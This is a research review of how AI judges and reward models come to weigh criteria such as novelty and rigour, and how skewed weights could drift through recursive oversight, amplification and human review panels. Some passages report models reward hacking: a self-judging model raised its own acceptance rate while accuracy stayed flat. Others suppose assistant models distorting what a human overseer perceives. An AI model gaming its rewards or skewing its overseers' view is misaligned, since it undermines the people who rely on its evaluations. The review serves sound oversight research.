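Giving two base models the same data shows that the base matters, but not how much it matters compared with the data. Training each base model on each of several datasets makes that comparison possible. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this design in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to study cognitive biases in language models, such as anchoring. A model shows anchoring if, after being asked whether it would allocate more than 74% of a budget, it chooses a higher figure than it otherwise would.

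In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual set of instructions and, separately, on the other's. They ran every combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They then measured 32 biases in each model and checked whether models with similar biases shared a base model or fine-tuning data.

Base models explained the pattern better than fine-tuning data did. On a measure of how well a grouping separates the models, where 1 is perfect, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Even 0.104 is weak separation. When the analysis kept the scores for individual scenarios, grouping by base model scored 0.066 and grouping by fine-tuning data 0.034. Both beat chance, so the fine-tuning data also had some influence. Itzhak and colleagues mostly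 used LoRA too, but they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned, so it is less likely that LoRA alone explains why base models matter so much.

A criterion weight is a trade-off between two good things, unlike anchoring, which is an error in reasoning. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, measured trade-offs directly, in situations that call for tact. In one, someone who baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. A language model receives the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and chooses what the expert would say from eight phrases (four descriptive words and their negations). Calling a one-star cake terrible is informative but unkind. People who want to be both honest and kind often choose something indirect, such as "not amazing".

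Murthy and colleagues explained these choices with a weighted sum from earlier research on human politeness:

value of a phrase = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

Information is how well a listener could infer the true opinion from the phrase. Kindness is how good an opinion the listener would infer. Impression is how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The speaker should choose phrases with higher values more often, so the researchers could infer a model's three weights from its choices.

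They did this repeatedly during eight training runs, which combined two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both instruction-tuned), two preference datasets and two training algorithms. The weights moved most in the first quarter of training. Throughout training, Qwen gave more weight to information and less to impression than Llama did. Training on UltraFeedback, whose AI-generated labels reward truthfulness and following instructions, led both models to give information a higher weight. Training on HH-RLHF, which contains human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, led to a higher weight on kindness. But neither dataset brought the two base models to the same weights. The choice of algorithm mattered less.

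Of these experiments, Murthy and colleagues' comes closest to showing that training changes how much weight a judge gives each criterion. Their measurement differs from Christian's, but both show an early shift followed by a lasting difference. Still, the weights describe a model's predictions of how a person would speak, and a model could be tactful about a bad cake but severe when grading an essay. One algorithm also used a reward model trained on parts of both datasets, which makes the datasets harder to compare.

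### When the preference data dominates

An older experiment, however, seems to show that a judge's base model does not strongly influence its verdicts. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) trained three judges on the same evaluations. Two used Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter language model; one wrote out its verdicts and the other produced them as classifications. The third used DeBERTa, a model about twenty times smaller with a different architecture. On a common set of answers, the three judges' scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another, but at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's. If base models strongly influenced verdicts, the DeBERTa judge's scores should have differed more from those of the Vicuna judges.

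The two results are compatible if preference data controls a judge's verdicts on material similar to that data, and the base model has more influence elsewhere. Huang's judges scored answers much like those they had trained on. Christian's reward models were tested on questions such as whether love is greater than freedom, which preference data from chatbot conversations hardly ever settles. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results Huang and colleagues got when they tested judges beyond what they had been trained on.

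One study tested four publicly available judges, JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, which other researchers had fine-tuned on evaluations by people, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Each did well on its own test. Prometheus had learned to grade one answer at a time, and its grades had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference grades. But on PandaLM's test, it picked the better of two answers only 29% of the time. Having it grade the two answers separately and comparing the grades raised this to 45%. JudgeLM had learned to compare pairs, and its grades for single answers had a correlation of only 0.40 with the reference grades.

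Asking the judges to focus on one quality also had little effect. Auto-J and Prometheus detected factual errors or toxic language about as well with their usual prompt as with a prompt that named the quality. On a safety test, however, the specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 72% to 87%. If training has mostly fixed which qualities a judge rewards, a developer can't rely on a rubric to correct its priorities.

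Another test used pairs in which the wrong answer was better on the surface, such as by being more fluent or longer. The four judges chose the right answer between 17% and 47% of the time, worse than guessing, while GPT-4 did so 64% to 77% of the time. Accuracy scores alone can't show whether the four judges put too much weight on polish or failed to see that the polished answer was wrong.

These were small judges built on models from 2023, but later work also found problems with generalisation. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested whether judges trained on answers from current models could evaluate answers from newer ones. Most had difficulty with the newer answers but did fairly well on answers from older models. All did somewhat worse on questions they hadn't seen in training. A judge's measured priorities could therefore change as the work it evaluates changes, even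 without retraining.

### Favour for the students of related models

A model might also pick up another model's preferences from the text it is trained on. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied whether a judge favours models trained on the judge's own output or on that of a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against one another.

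The researchers' preference leakage score measures how much more each of two judges favors its own student than the other judge does. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in only 45%. The average is 52.5%, and GPT-4o's figure is 7.5 points above it, an excess of 14.3%. Gemini's student wins 55% of comparisons when Gemini judges and 40% when GPT-4o does, so Gemini's excess is 7.5 ÷ 47.5, or 15.8%. The score is the mean of the two excesses, about 15%. When the students are evenly matched, the score roughly equals the gap, in percentage points, between the two judges' win rates for a student.

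With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a larger student, Qwen-2.5-14B. So judges commonly favour their own students, but not always, and both pairs with high scores included Gemini.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the source of the student's training data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral student:

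| Source of the student's training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model in the judge's family but a different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, which the researchers call inheritance, the judge's answers trained one model, and that model's answers trained the student. The favour was almost as strong after this extra step. It was much weaker when judge and source were separate members of a family. Part of the drop in the last row may be due to its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were older and weaker than the others. A judge that chooses more randomly will show less favour to any model.

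The judges did about as well as guessing when asked to recognise their students' answers, so their preference did not come from recognising them. They seem to have responded to style. In a version of the test with a newer judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect.

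The score also depended on how the student learned. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% in a variant where the student first trained on text by people, and GPT-4o or Gemini then only marked which of two answers was better. The student therefore seems to have picked up less of the judge's taste from its choices than from its writing, though this was a single comparison with one small student.

Preference leakage is evidence about the students' training, not the judges'. The judges were all finished models, and no one changed their training to see whether their preferences would change. A judge may favour the style of related models because training gave them all the same preferences, or because familiar text is easier for it to process. Neither explanation requires the judge to give unusual weight to rigour or novelty.

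### From values to criterion weights

A reward model's score for a word is also different from the weight it gives the corresponding quality. In the training runs by Christian and colleagues, the Llama-based model lowered its score for "accuracy" as an answer to what the greatest thing in the world is. This doesn't show that the model learned to give less weight to accuracy when scoring answers. The same caution applies to "freedom" and "love". Christian and colleagues note that searches for the best two-token and nine-token answers gave similar results to the one-word searches, but nine tokens is still far shorter than a research paper.

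Judges may still inherit criterion weights from their base models to some extent. Base models have lasting effects on one-word values, cognitive biases and the balance between honesty and kindness, so they probably also affect the balance between novelty and rigour. Preference data might override the base model on qualities that the data often tests, such as correctness. Novelty probably decides few comparisons in chatbot data, so the base model could have more influence on how judges weigh it. This is a guess, because none of these experiments measured weights on such criteria before and after training.

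Cao and colleagues' audit fitted weights to judges that had already been trained. To trace a judge's preferences to its training, they propose training one base model on the same pairs of responses with different target trade-offs, and measuring its judgments of each quality and its overall choices before and after. They suggest comparing labels that name only the winner with labels that also state the desired trade-off.

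For novelty and rigour, the researchers could collect pairs of papers and label each pair twice, once with evaluator A's weights and once with evaluator B's. They would then train two copies of the same base model, one on each set of labels. The labels would differ only on pairs like P and Q, so only those pairs could teach the copies different priorities. If one pair in ten is like that, 100,000 pairs would contain only 10,000 such pairs, so the researchers would need to choose the pairs deliberately.

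Both copies would then judge the same set of new papers, and the researchers would estimate from the verdicts how much weight each copy gives each criterion. The papers should have known scores on each criterion, like the imaginary test-takers in Cai's study, so that a difference in perception isn't mistaken for a difference in weights. The researchers could also help check for differences in perception by asking each copy which paper is more rigorous, but an ordinary reward model can't answer because it produces only a score. They could instead edit a paper to change one quality and measure how much the reward model's score changes.

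The reverse experiment would give the same labels to different base models. Combining the two produces a crossed design like Itzhak's. The table shows invented results for two base models, X and Y, where each number is the weight on novelty and the rest of the weight goes to rigour:

| What determines the weights | X, A's labels | X, B's labels | Y, A's labels | Y, B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
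| Preference data only | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Base model only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both equally | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Each cell would need several runs with different random seeds. In Itzhak's experiment, some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another, so a difference of 0.1 between two single runs could easily be chance. The researchers should also measure the weights on papers from a field that the training data didn't cover. If the base model mainly influences judgments where training data is lacking, its influence should be larger on those papers.

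Artificial labels would show whether training can change how a judge weighs qualities, but not whether judges' usual training does. To test that, researchers could train copies of the same base model on the choices of experts and of lay readers, on those of reviewers in two different fields, or on tasks with answers that a computer can check. These comparisons are harder to interpret, because experts' labels could change how a judge perceives papers as well as how it weighs their qualities.

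## How skewed weights would carry through recursive oversight

A judge that puts too much weight on novelty does limited harm if it only ranks finished papers. It can do more harm if a developer uses its verdicts to train the models that write papers, or to train the next judge. No published experiment seems to have tracked how the weight on each criterion changes over several rounds of such training, but the simple models below, which use invented numbers, illustrate what might happen.

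### What a skewed judge selects

Suppose a model writes 16 papers and a judge picks the best one, which the model then learns to imitate. Novelty and rigour vary independently from paper to paper, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge gives novelty a weight of w and rigour the rest:

overall score = w × novelty + (1 − w) × rigour

The overall scores also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of s = √(w² + (1 − w)²). The best of 16 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning paper's overall score averages 1.766 × s. By the usual regression formula, each extra point of overall score comes with w ÷ s² extra points of novelty. Multiplying the two gives the winner's novelty, and the same reasoning gives its rigour:

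average novelty of the winner = 1.766 × w ÷ s

average rigour of the winner = 1.766 × (1 − w) ÷ s

| Weight on novelty | Gain in novelty | Gain in rigour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 1.71 | 0.43 |

If the developer wanted equal weights, the papers chosen by the judge in the last row have an average overall quality of 1.07 instead of 1.25. Overall quality falls by only 14%, but the gain in rigour falls by about two thirds. A developer who tracks only an overall score could easily miss this.

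The result depends on the correlation between novelty and rigour. If it is −0.5, the judge with a weight of 0.8 on novelty picks papers that are 0.49 standard deviations less rigorous than average. If it is +0.5, the same judge picks papers that are 1.16 standard deviations more rigorous than average, even though it gives rigour little weight.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Under the formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty, average novelty rises by β × w and average rigour by β × (1 − w), again assuming independent bell curves. Harder training widens the gap between the two gains but keeps them in proportion to the weights.

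### How the weights would drift

Now suppose each judge learns from the previous judge's verdicts, while its base model pulls it towards some other weight, b. If λ is the strength of that pull, the weight on novelty changes like this:

w(t+1) = (1 − λ) × w(t) + λ × b

Let the first judge have the intended weight of 0.5, with b = 0.8 and λ = 0.2. The next judge's weight is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56. Subtracting b from both sides of the equation shows that the distance from b shrinks by a fifth in every round, so after t rounds:

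w(t) = b + (1 − λ)^t × (w(0) − b)

After ten rounds the weight is 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.107, or about 0.77. No round changes the weight by more than 0.06, so someone comparing each judge with its predecessor might not notice a problem.

Human labels slow the drift and change where it ends. If a quarter of each round's labels come from people with a weight of 0.5, the labels' average weight is 0.75 × w(t) + 0.125. The new judge's weight is 0.8 times that average plus 0.16, which simplifies to 0.6 × w(t) + 0.26. The weight stops changing at 0.65, where 0.4 × w = 0.26.

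| Share of labels from people | Weight on novelty in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| All | 0.56 |

Some of the base model's preference remains even with human labels alone, because λ stays at 0.2. Differences persist between reward models trained on the same preference data, which suggests that λ is above zero for some values. For novelty and rigour, both λ and b are unknown.

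### The theory of iterated learning

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) mathematically analyzes such a chain, in which each learner learns a language from the previous learner's utterances. Every learner starts with the same prior, a probability for each possible language before hearing any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

Suppose each learner then picks a language at random, in proportion to the language's updated probability. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chance that a learner speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke. With two languages, their result has the same form as the drift equation, where w(t) is the chance that learner t speaks the first language and b is that language's prior probability.

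Learners who always pick the most probable language can turn a slight preference into an almost universal one. In an example from the paper, two languages agree on half of all objects and speakers make errors 5% of the time. If the prior probability of the first language is 0.6, learners who pick at random end up speaking it 60% of the time. By the paper's formula, learners who pick the most probable language end up speaking it about 95% of the time, as they would with any prior between 0.5 and 0.95. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can be interpreted as picking the most probable hypothesis. The drift equation may therefore underestimate how far AI judges would drift.

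Experiments with people support the general idea. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish and colleagues (2007) had each participant learn a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers, and the chains converged on the relationship that people find easiest to learn. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), this took between one and four generations, and similar dynamics appear in learners trained by gradient-based methods, such as neural networks. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes chains of adults who gradually removed all unpredictable variation from an artificial language, although each adult had only a weak bias against it.

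More data slows convergence. In the simplest continuous version, where the learner's prior and the errors in the data both follow bell curves, quadrupling the number of labels would cut λ from 0.2 to about 0.06. The weight after ten rounds would then be 0.64 instead of 0.77, but it would still converge to 0.8. *Bias and population structure in the actuation of sound change* (2015) also finds, in a model of pronunciation, that the average converges to the average of the prior. A developer could limit this drift by giving each round more data than the last. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves that increasing the sample size on a suitable schedule can keep later learners close to the first one.

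### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

In the basic theory, nobody corrects the chain after it starts, but in the original proposals for recursive oversight, a person takes part in every round.

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. In this method, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The developer trains a new model to produce the combined answer directly, and copies of that model answer the easier questions in the next round.

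Suppose the person has to judge which of two papers is better. If they ask the copies only how the papers compare on novelty and on rigour, the person's own weights determine the verdict in every round. The base model still shifts the new model from 0.5 to 0.56, but the shift doesn't accumulate, because the next round starts again from the person's weights. The weights can drift if the person also asks the copies which paper is better overall, or which quality matters more in this case. They can also drift if the developer saves labour by training a model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, since that model has a base model of its own.

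In recursive reward modelling, models from earlier rounds help a person evaluate the finished work. Leike and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a fantasy novel. Assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose, so the person doesn't have to read the whole book.

The person's weights should not drift directly, because the person still gives the final verdict, but the assistants influence what the person perceives. Suppose the person weights novelty and rigour equally, and paper P leads by three points on novelty while paper Q leads by three on rigour. The papers should tie. If an assistant plays down faults in the methods, so that Q's lead in rigour looks like only 1.5 points, P wins by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. A reward model trained on verdicts like this would learn to give novelty twice the weight of rigour. An audit of the person's own weights would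 find nothing wrong, but having the person judge some papers without help could reveal the problem.

### Loops that researchers have run

Several recent experiments have trained models on their own verdicts or those of related judges. These experiments measured accuracy, variety or personality traits, so they test parts of the mechanism but not the drift of criterion weights.

The clearest failure is in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). A small Qwen3 model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the solution, as a control, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, so the judge's verdicts caused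 the inflation.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, because only wrong answers can be accepted by mistake. When models reasoned step by step and got 76% to 88% of answers right before training, the gap was only 8.6 to 12.5 percentage points. The fault was also in the judge's perception, since it mistook plausible answers for correct ones.

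Other judges have been more reliable when used for training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward was a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct, adjusted to match how often such answers were correct. The average reward never exceeded the trained model's true accuracy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training with judges that did not reason before giving a verdict led to severe reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing better work. Models trained with reasoning judges also improved according to a larger judge not used in training. But the larger judge was another language model, so this test could have missed any preference it shared with the smaller judges.

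Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, came closest to a chain of judges. They trained a Llama model on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review papers from 2024. They then trained four successors on different mixtures of those AI reviews and the official ones, and compared their reviews of 2,000 other papers:

| Share of AI reviews in training | Variety of ratings (entropy) | Average difference between reviews of the same paper |
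|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.31 | 0.159 |
| 33% | 2.14 | 0.153 |
| 100% | 2.18 | 0.142 |

The successors trained on AI reviews gave fewer low ratings and more middling ones. When they trained only on AI reviews, the share of papers rated 3 fell from 20.1% to 11.2%, and the share rated 6 rose from 33.4% to 40.0%. Reviews of the same paper became about 11% more alike. When Ho and colleagues added another round, AI reviews had a stronger effect on models whose predecessors had also trained on them.

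This is good evidence that chains of reviewers lose variety, but it doesn't show that they lean further towards novelty or rigour. A loss of variety could still affect criterion weights if unusual priorities are among the first to disappear.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found much less amplification. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or misanthropy, then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' output. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait usually persisted or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, it grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was also fragile. In one case, a trait that grew with 24 initial examples faded with 26.

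These results are less reassuring than they look, because they partly agree with the drift equation. Roe and colleagues added the traits to models that didn't have them, so a model that lost a trait was returning to its original tendencies. Traits also lasted longer when each round used more data, as the theory of iterated learning predicts. If a developer teaches a judge equal weights, those weights are also an addition to the base model and could fade in the same way.

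Traits did grow reliably in a different setup, where each round continued training the previous round's model and rewarded its latest answers over the original model's. Restarting from the original model mostly stopped the growth. The drift equation can't produce it because the equation never moves the weight past b.

A loop that rewards a model's own confidence can amplify a skewed preference. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. They prove that the harm from starting with low confidence shrinks exponentially over the rounds, but the loop need not correct a wrong preference. With β = 1, the ideal update squares the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers. If a judge preferred P to Q with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio would start at 1.5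 and grow to 2.25, 5.1 and 25.6 over three rounds. The judge would then choose P about 96% of the time.

### Does changing the weights change the trained model?

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested how a judge's weights affect the model it trains. Each prompt had a list of yes-or-no criteria, and an answer's reward was the weighted share of criteria it met. One version of the reward weighted all criteria equally. In another, a language model compared the criteria two at a time to decide which mattered more, and the researchers calculated weights from its choices. They trained three small models with each kind of reward.

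The table shows how often each model's answers won on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, after a correction for length:

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Weights from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.71% | 19.07% | 23.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.08% | 33.83% | 37.66% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.14% | 43.70% | 46.39% |

The smallest model improved by 40.87% in relative terms with the new weights, against 14.12% with equal weights. These percentages are large partly because the model started so low. The difference between the two weightings was 4.5 percentage points for that model and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. Still, this is direct evidence that criterion weights affect the model a judge trains. It does not show which qualities of the answers changed, because the benchmark measures only which answer wins overall.

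Weights do not always matter this much. *RUBAS* (2026) trained three models to act more safely, either with weights a judge chose for each task or with one fixed set. Safety scores differed by 0.1 to 3.0 points out of 100, and usefulness scores by at most one point. Both sets of weights may have been sensible, or the criteria may have mostly risen together, in which case the selection model also predicts a smaller effect.

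### Would human labels stop the drift?

Fresh human labels should help, and some evidence suggests that they do. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training in which each new reward model learned from fresh labels, supplied by a much larger reward model instead of humans. The trained models exploited errors in the reward less with each round, especially when the researchers kept the labels from all earlier rounds, but some exploitation remained. Earlier studies summarised in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) also found that mixing in enough real data can stabilise repeated training on a model's own output.

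How much human labelling is enough depends on the task. In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, two thirds of official reviews did not prevent ratings from bunching together. A full round of official reviews made models with different histories about equally varied again, so the damage was at least partly reversible. Human labels also pull a judge towards the labellers' own weights, which may not be the intended ones. If the labellers rely on AI summaries, as in recursive reward modelling, their labels constrain the judge less than they appear to.

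### Would checkable outcomes stop it?

Checking a judge's scores against results can correct the judge without anyone having to decide whose taste is right. Zhou's control experiment did this for correct answers. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) applies the same kind of check to the weights in a system that scores coding agents partway through a task. A language model writes the criteria and proposes weights, but these weights can overvalue secondary behaviour. The system therefore adjusts them so that the scores rank past attempts as closely as possible to how they turned out.

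Research is harder to check, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores research choices by their results. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test designs experiments, a fixed coding model runs them, and the model under test decides what to try next. The final score comes from data the model never sees. An experiment that looks novel or rigorous raises the score only if it leads to a better result.

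Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The models' errors were about halfway between the error from guessing that the last score would repeat and the lowest error that random variation allows. A developer could test an AI judge similarly, by checking whether the experiments it prefers go on to do better. *rTaste* (2026) uses a related design. Its research agents rank five cheap experiments and forecast, before running them, whether each will meet a set threshold.

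TasteVal covers the part of research that is easiest to check. Its tasks have quick, reliable scores, and the models do not choose which problem to work on. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks this could be chance. Without the scoring method, the models had to build their own tests of progress, as researchers usually do, and the older model's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

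The benchmark also provides little evidence about how much novelty is worth. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a structurally new component, nor did any of the experts'. An outcome measure can correct the weight on novelty only if some of the work is novel and the test runs long enough for the benefits to appear. Such a measure can also be biased, as citation counts are.

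### Would different base models cancel out?

A developer could also change the base model from round to round. If the base models in the drift equation alternate between b = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the weight eventually alternates between about 0.53 and 0.47, close to the intended 0.5. If they alternate between 0.8 and 0.6 instead, the weight settles around 0.7.

Alternating base models brings the weight to roughly the average of the models' preferences, which reduces the skew only if the models are skewed in opposite directions. Developers who train on similar text, or on one another's output, may produce base models that are all skewed the same way. A panel of judges in each round has the same limitation.

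## What changing a human panel does

Organisers of human panels have tried choosing more varied members, imposing common weights, training members, having them discuss their scores, and redesigning the review. Researchers often judge these remedies by whether members agree more afterwards, which is a poor test for a shared bias. Suppose two members of a three-person panel use evaluator A's weights (0.6 on novelty, 0.4 on rigour) and the third uses B's, which are the reverse. The intended weights are equal, so papers P and Q should tie.

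| Change to the panel | Scores for P | Scores for Q | P's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8, 6.8, 6.2 | 6.2, 6.2, 6.8 | 0.2 |
| A second B replaces one A | 6.8, 6.2, 6.2 | 6.2, 6.8, 6.8 | −0.2 |
| B adopts A's weights | 6.8, 6.8, 6.8 | 6.2, 6.2, 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Everyone adopts equal weights | 6.5, 6.5, 6.5 | 6.5, 6.5, 6.5 | 0 |

The last two panels agree perfectly, but one of them is three times as far from the intended result as the original panel was.

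### Mixed expertise

Organisers seldom know how much weight each reviewer gives to each quality, so they can't select reviewers on that basis. They can choose people with different expertise and hope that their priorities differ too. In *Evaluating novelty*, Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2017) studied how this worked at a large engineering consultancy, where panels of senior staff divided up the research budget. They examined all 556 research proposals that employees submitted from 2006 to 2008. Panels could fund part of a request, and on average they granted 61% of the money requested.

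Like Boudreau and colleagues, the researchers measured a proposal's novelty by its share of new keyword pairs, but they counted a pair as new if it was missing from the firm's own expertise directory. The average share was 0.23. They drew 574 keywords from the skill profiles of 3,131 employees. To measure a panel's diversity, they sorted the keywords into 19 areas of engineering and calculated how far apart the members' profiles were. They measured workload as the total length of the other proposals at the same meeting.

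Panels gave the largest share of the requested money to proposals with a novelty of about 0.26, and smaller shares to proposals that were more or less novel. More diverse panels tolerated more novelty. In the full model, for applicants who didn't share an office with a panel member, the funded share peaked at a novelty of 0.44 for a panel of average diversity and at 0.29 for a panel one standard deviation less diverse. A workload one standard deviation above average lowered the peak from 0.44 to 0.33.

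The model's coefficients, unlike the position of the peak, show how much money was at stake. The table gives the predicted change in the share of the request that a panel grants. Real changes would be smaller, because a panel can't grant less than nothing or more than the full amount.

| Novelty of the proposal | One standard deviation more diversity | One standard deviation more workload |
|---|---|---|
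| 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| 0.23 (average) | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| 0.38 (90th percentile) | +0.01 | −0.24 |
| 0.50 | +0.33 | −0.42 |

So diversity helped only about the most novel tenth of proposals, and average ones did worse. For a proposal with a novelty of 0.50, a heavy workload more than cancelled the benefit of a diverse panel. Workload also hurt the least novel proposals, so busy panels didn't simply prefer the safest work. In the one panel for which Criscuolo and colleagues had the running order, novel proposals did worse when they came up later in the meeting, which fits their view that appreciating novelty takes attention.

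This is an observational study of one firm. Nobody assigned proposals to panels at random, and although the model adjusts for the panel, the year and many features of the proposals, diverse panels may have differed in other ways. The estimates for diversity are only about twice their standard errors, and few proposals were novel enough to benefit. The firm kept no good record of how projects turned out, so we can't tell whether the extra money for novel work was well spent.

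The study also can't show that diverse panels give novelty more weight, because the panels didn't score criteria separately. The researchers explain their result partly by perception, saying that a varied panel is more likely to include someone who understands at least part of an unusual proposal.

### A common set of weights

A more direct approach is to have someone other than the reviewers set the weights. At OSDI 2006, a computer systems conference, reviewers gave no overall score, and the chairs calculated one as a weighted combination of the criterion scores. This matches the last row of the first table if the chairs choose the right weights and reviewers don't adjust their criterion scores to get the result they want.

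Noothigattu and colleagues, who mention the OSDI case, doubted that chairs could write a good rule by hand, and proposed learning one from the reviews. They look for a single mapping f, from criterion scores to a recommendation, that comes as close as possible to the recommendations reviewers made. The loss function defines "close":

loss = [ sum over reviewers of ( sum over papers of |recommendation − f(criterion scores)|^p )^(q/p) ]^(1/q)

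The number p controls how one reviewer's gaps on different papers combine, and q controls how the totals for different reviewers combine. Higher values give large gaps more influence. With p = q = 1, the loss is the sum of all the gaps.

Since nobody knows the correct recommendation for a paper, p and q can't be tuned for accuracy. Noothigattu and colleagues instead chose them by asking which values give the method three properties:

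- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, so does the mapping.
- Efficiency: if one paper's recommendations, put in order, are at least as high as another's, its result is at least as high.
- Strategyproofness: a reviewer can't bring the results closer to their own opinion by misreporting it.

They proved that only p = q = 1 has all three. The proof assumes that every reviewer reads every paper and that reviewers give each paper the same criterion scores, disagreeing only about the overall recommendation. The method then gives each paper the median recommendation. If three reviewers recommend 4, 6 and 7, the median is 6, and the third reviewer can't raise it by falsely recommending a 10. With p = q = 2, the result would be the mean, and the false 10 would raise it from 5.7 to 6.7.

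Efficiency is less obvious. Suppose three reviewers give one paper 0, 1 and 0, and another paper 0, 0 and 0.5. The first paper has the better set of scores, but with p = 2 and q = 1 it gets 0.12, while the second gets 0.15.

The researchers applied the method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from IJCAI 2017, an AI conference. Reviewers had scored originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality. In the learned mapping, technical quality and significance had a strong, roughly linear influence. Writing and relevance mattered only when they were very good or very bad, a pattern a weighted sum can't represent.

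When the researchers used the mapping to select as many papers as the conference had accepted, 79.2% of their selection had also been accepted by the conference. About 135 of the 649 accepted papers would therefore have been rejected. Only part of that change comes from common weights, because the real decisions didn't depend on the scores alone, and the method also took the median of each paper's adjusted scores. Reviewers' own recommendations differed from the mapping's by an average of 0.47 points on a ten-point scale. That is close, but such a flexible mapping can match many individual recommendations without describing a real consensus.

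A learned mapping also reflects any leaning that most reviewers share. In the panel of two As and a B, the median scores are 6.8 for P and 6.2 for Q, so the common mapping is A's.

### Objections to the learned mapping

*No Agreement Without Loss*, a 2023 paper by Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, questioned whether anyone should use the method. One objection is that the median ignores too much. If four reviewers give one paper 8, 8, 3 and 8 and another 8, 8, 9 and 8, both get an 8, although the second is clearly ahead. A method could be required to rank the second paper higher, but the researchers proved that no continuous method can satisfy both this requirement and consensus and also be strategyproof.

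A more damaging objection is to the assumption that reviewers agree on the criterion scores, which they rarely do. Without that assumption, the three original properties fail for every finite choice of p and q. Barceló and colleagues recovered consensus and efficiency by rewording them to account for the criterion scores, but strategyproofness still failed, and tiny changes in a criterion score could greatly change the results.

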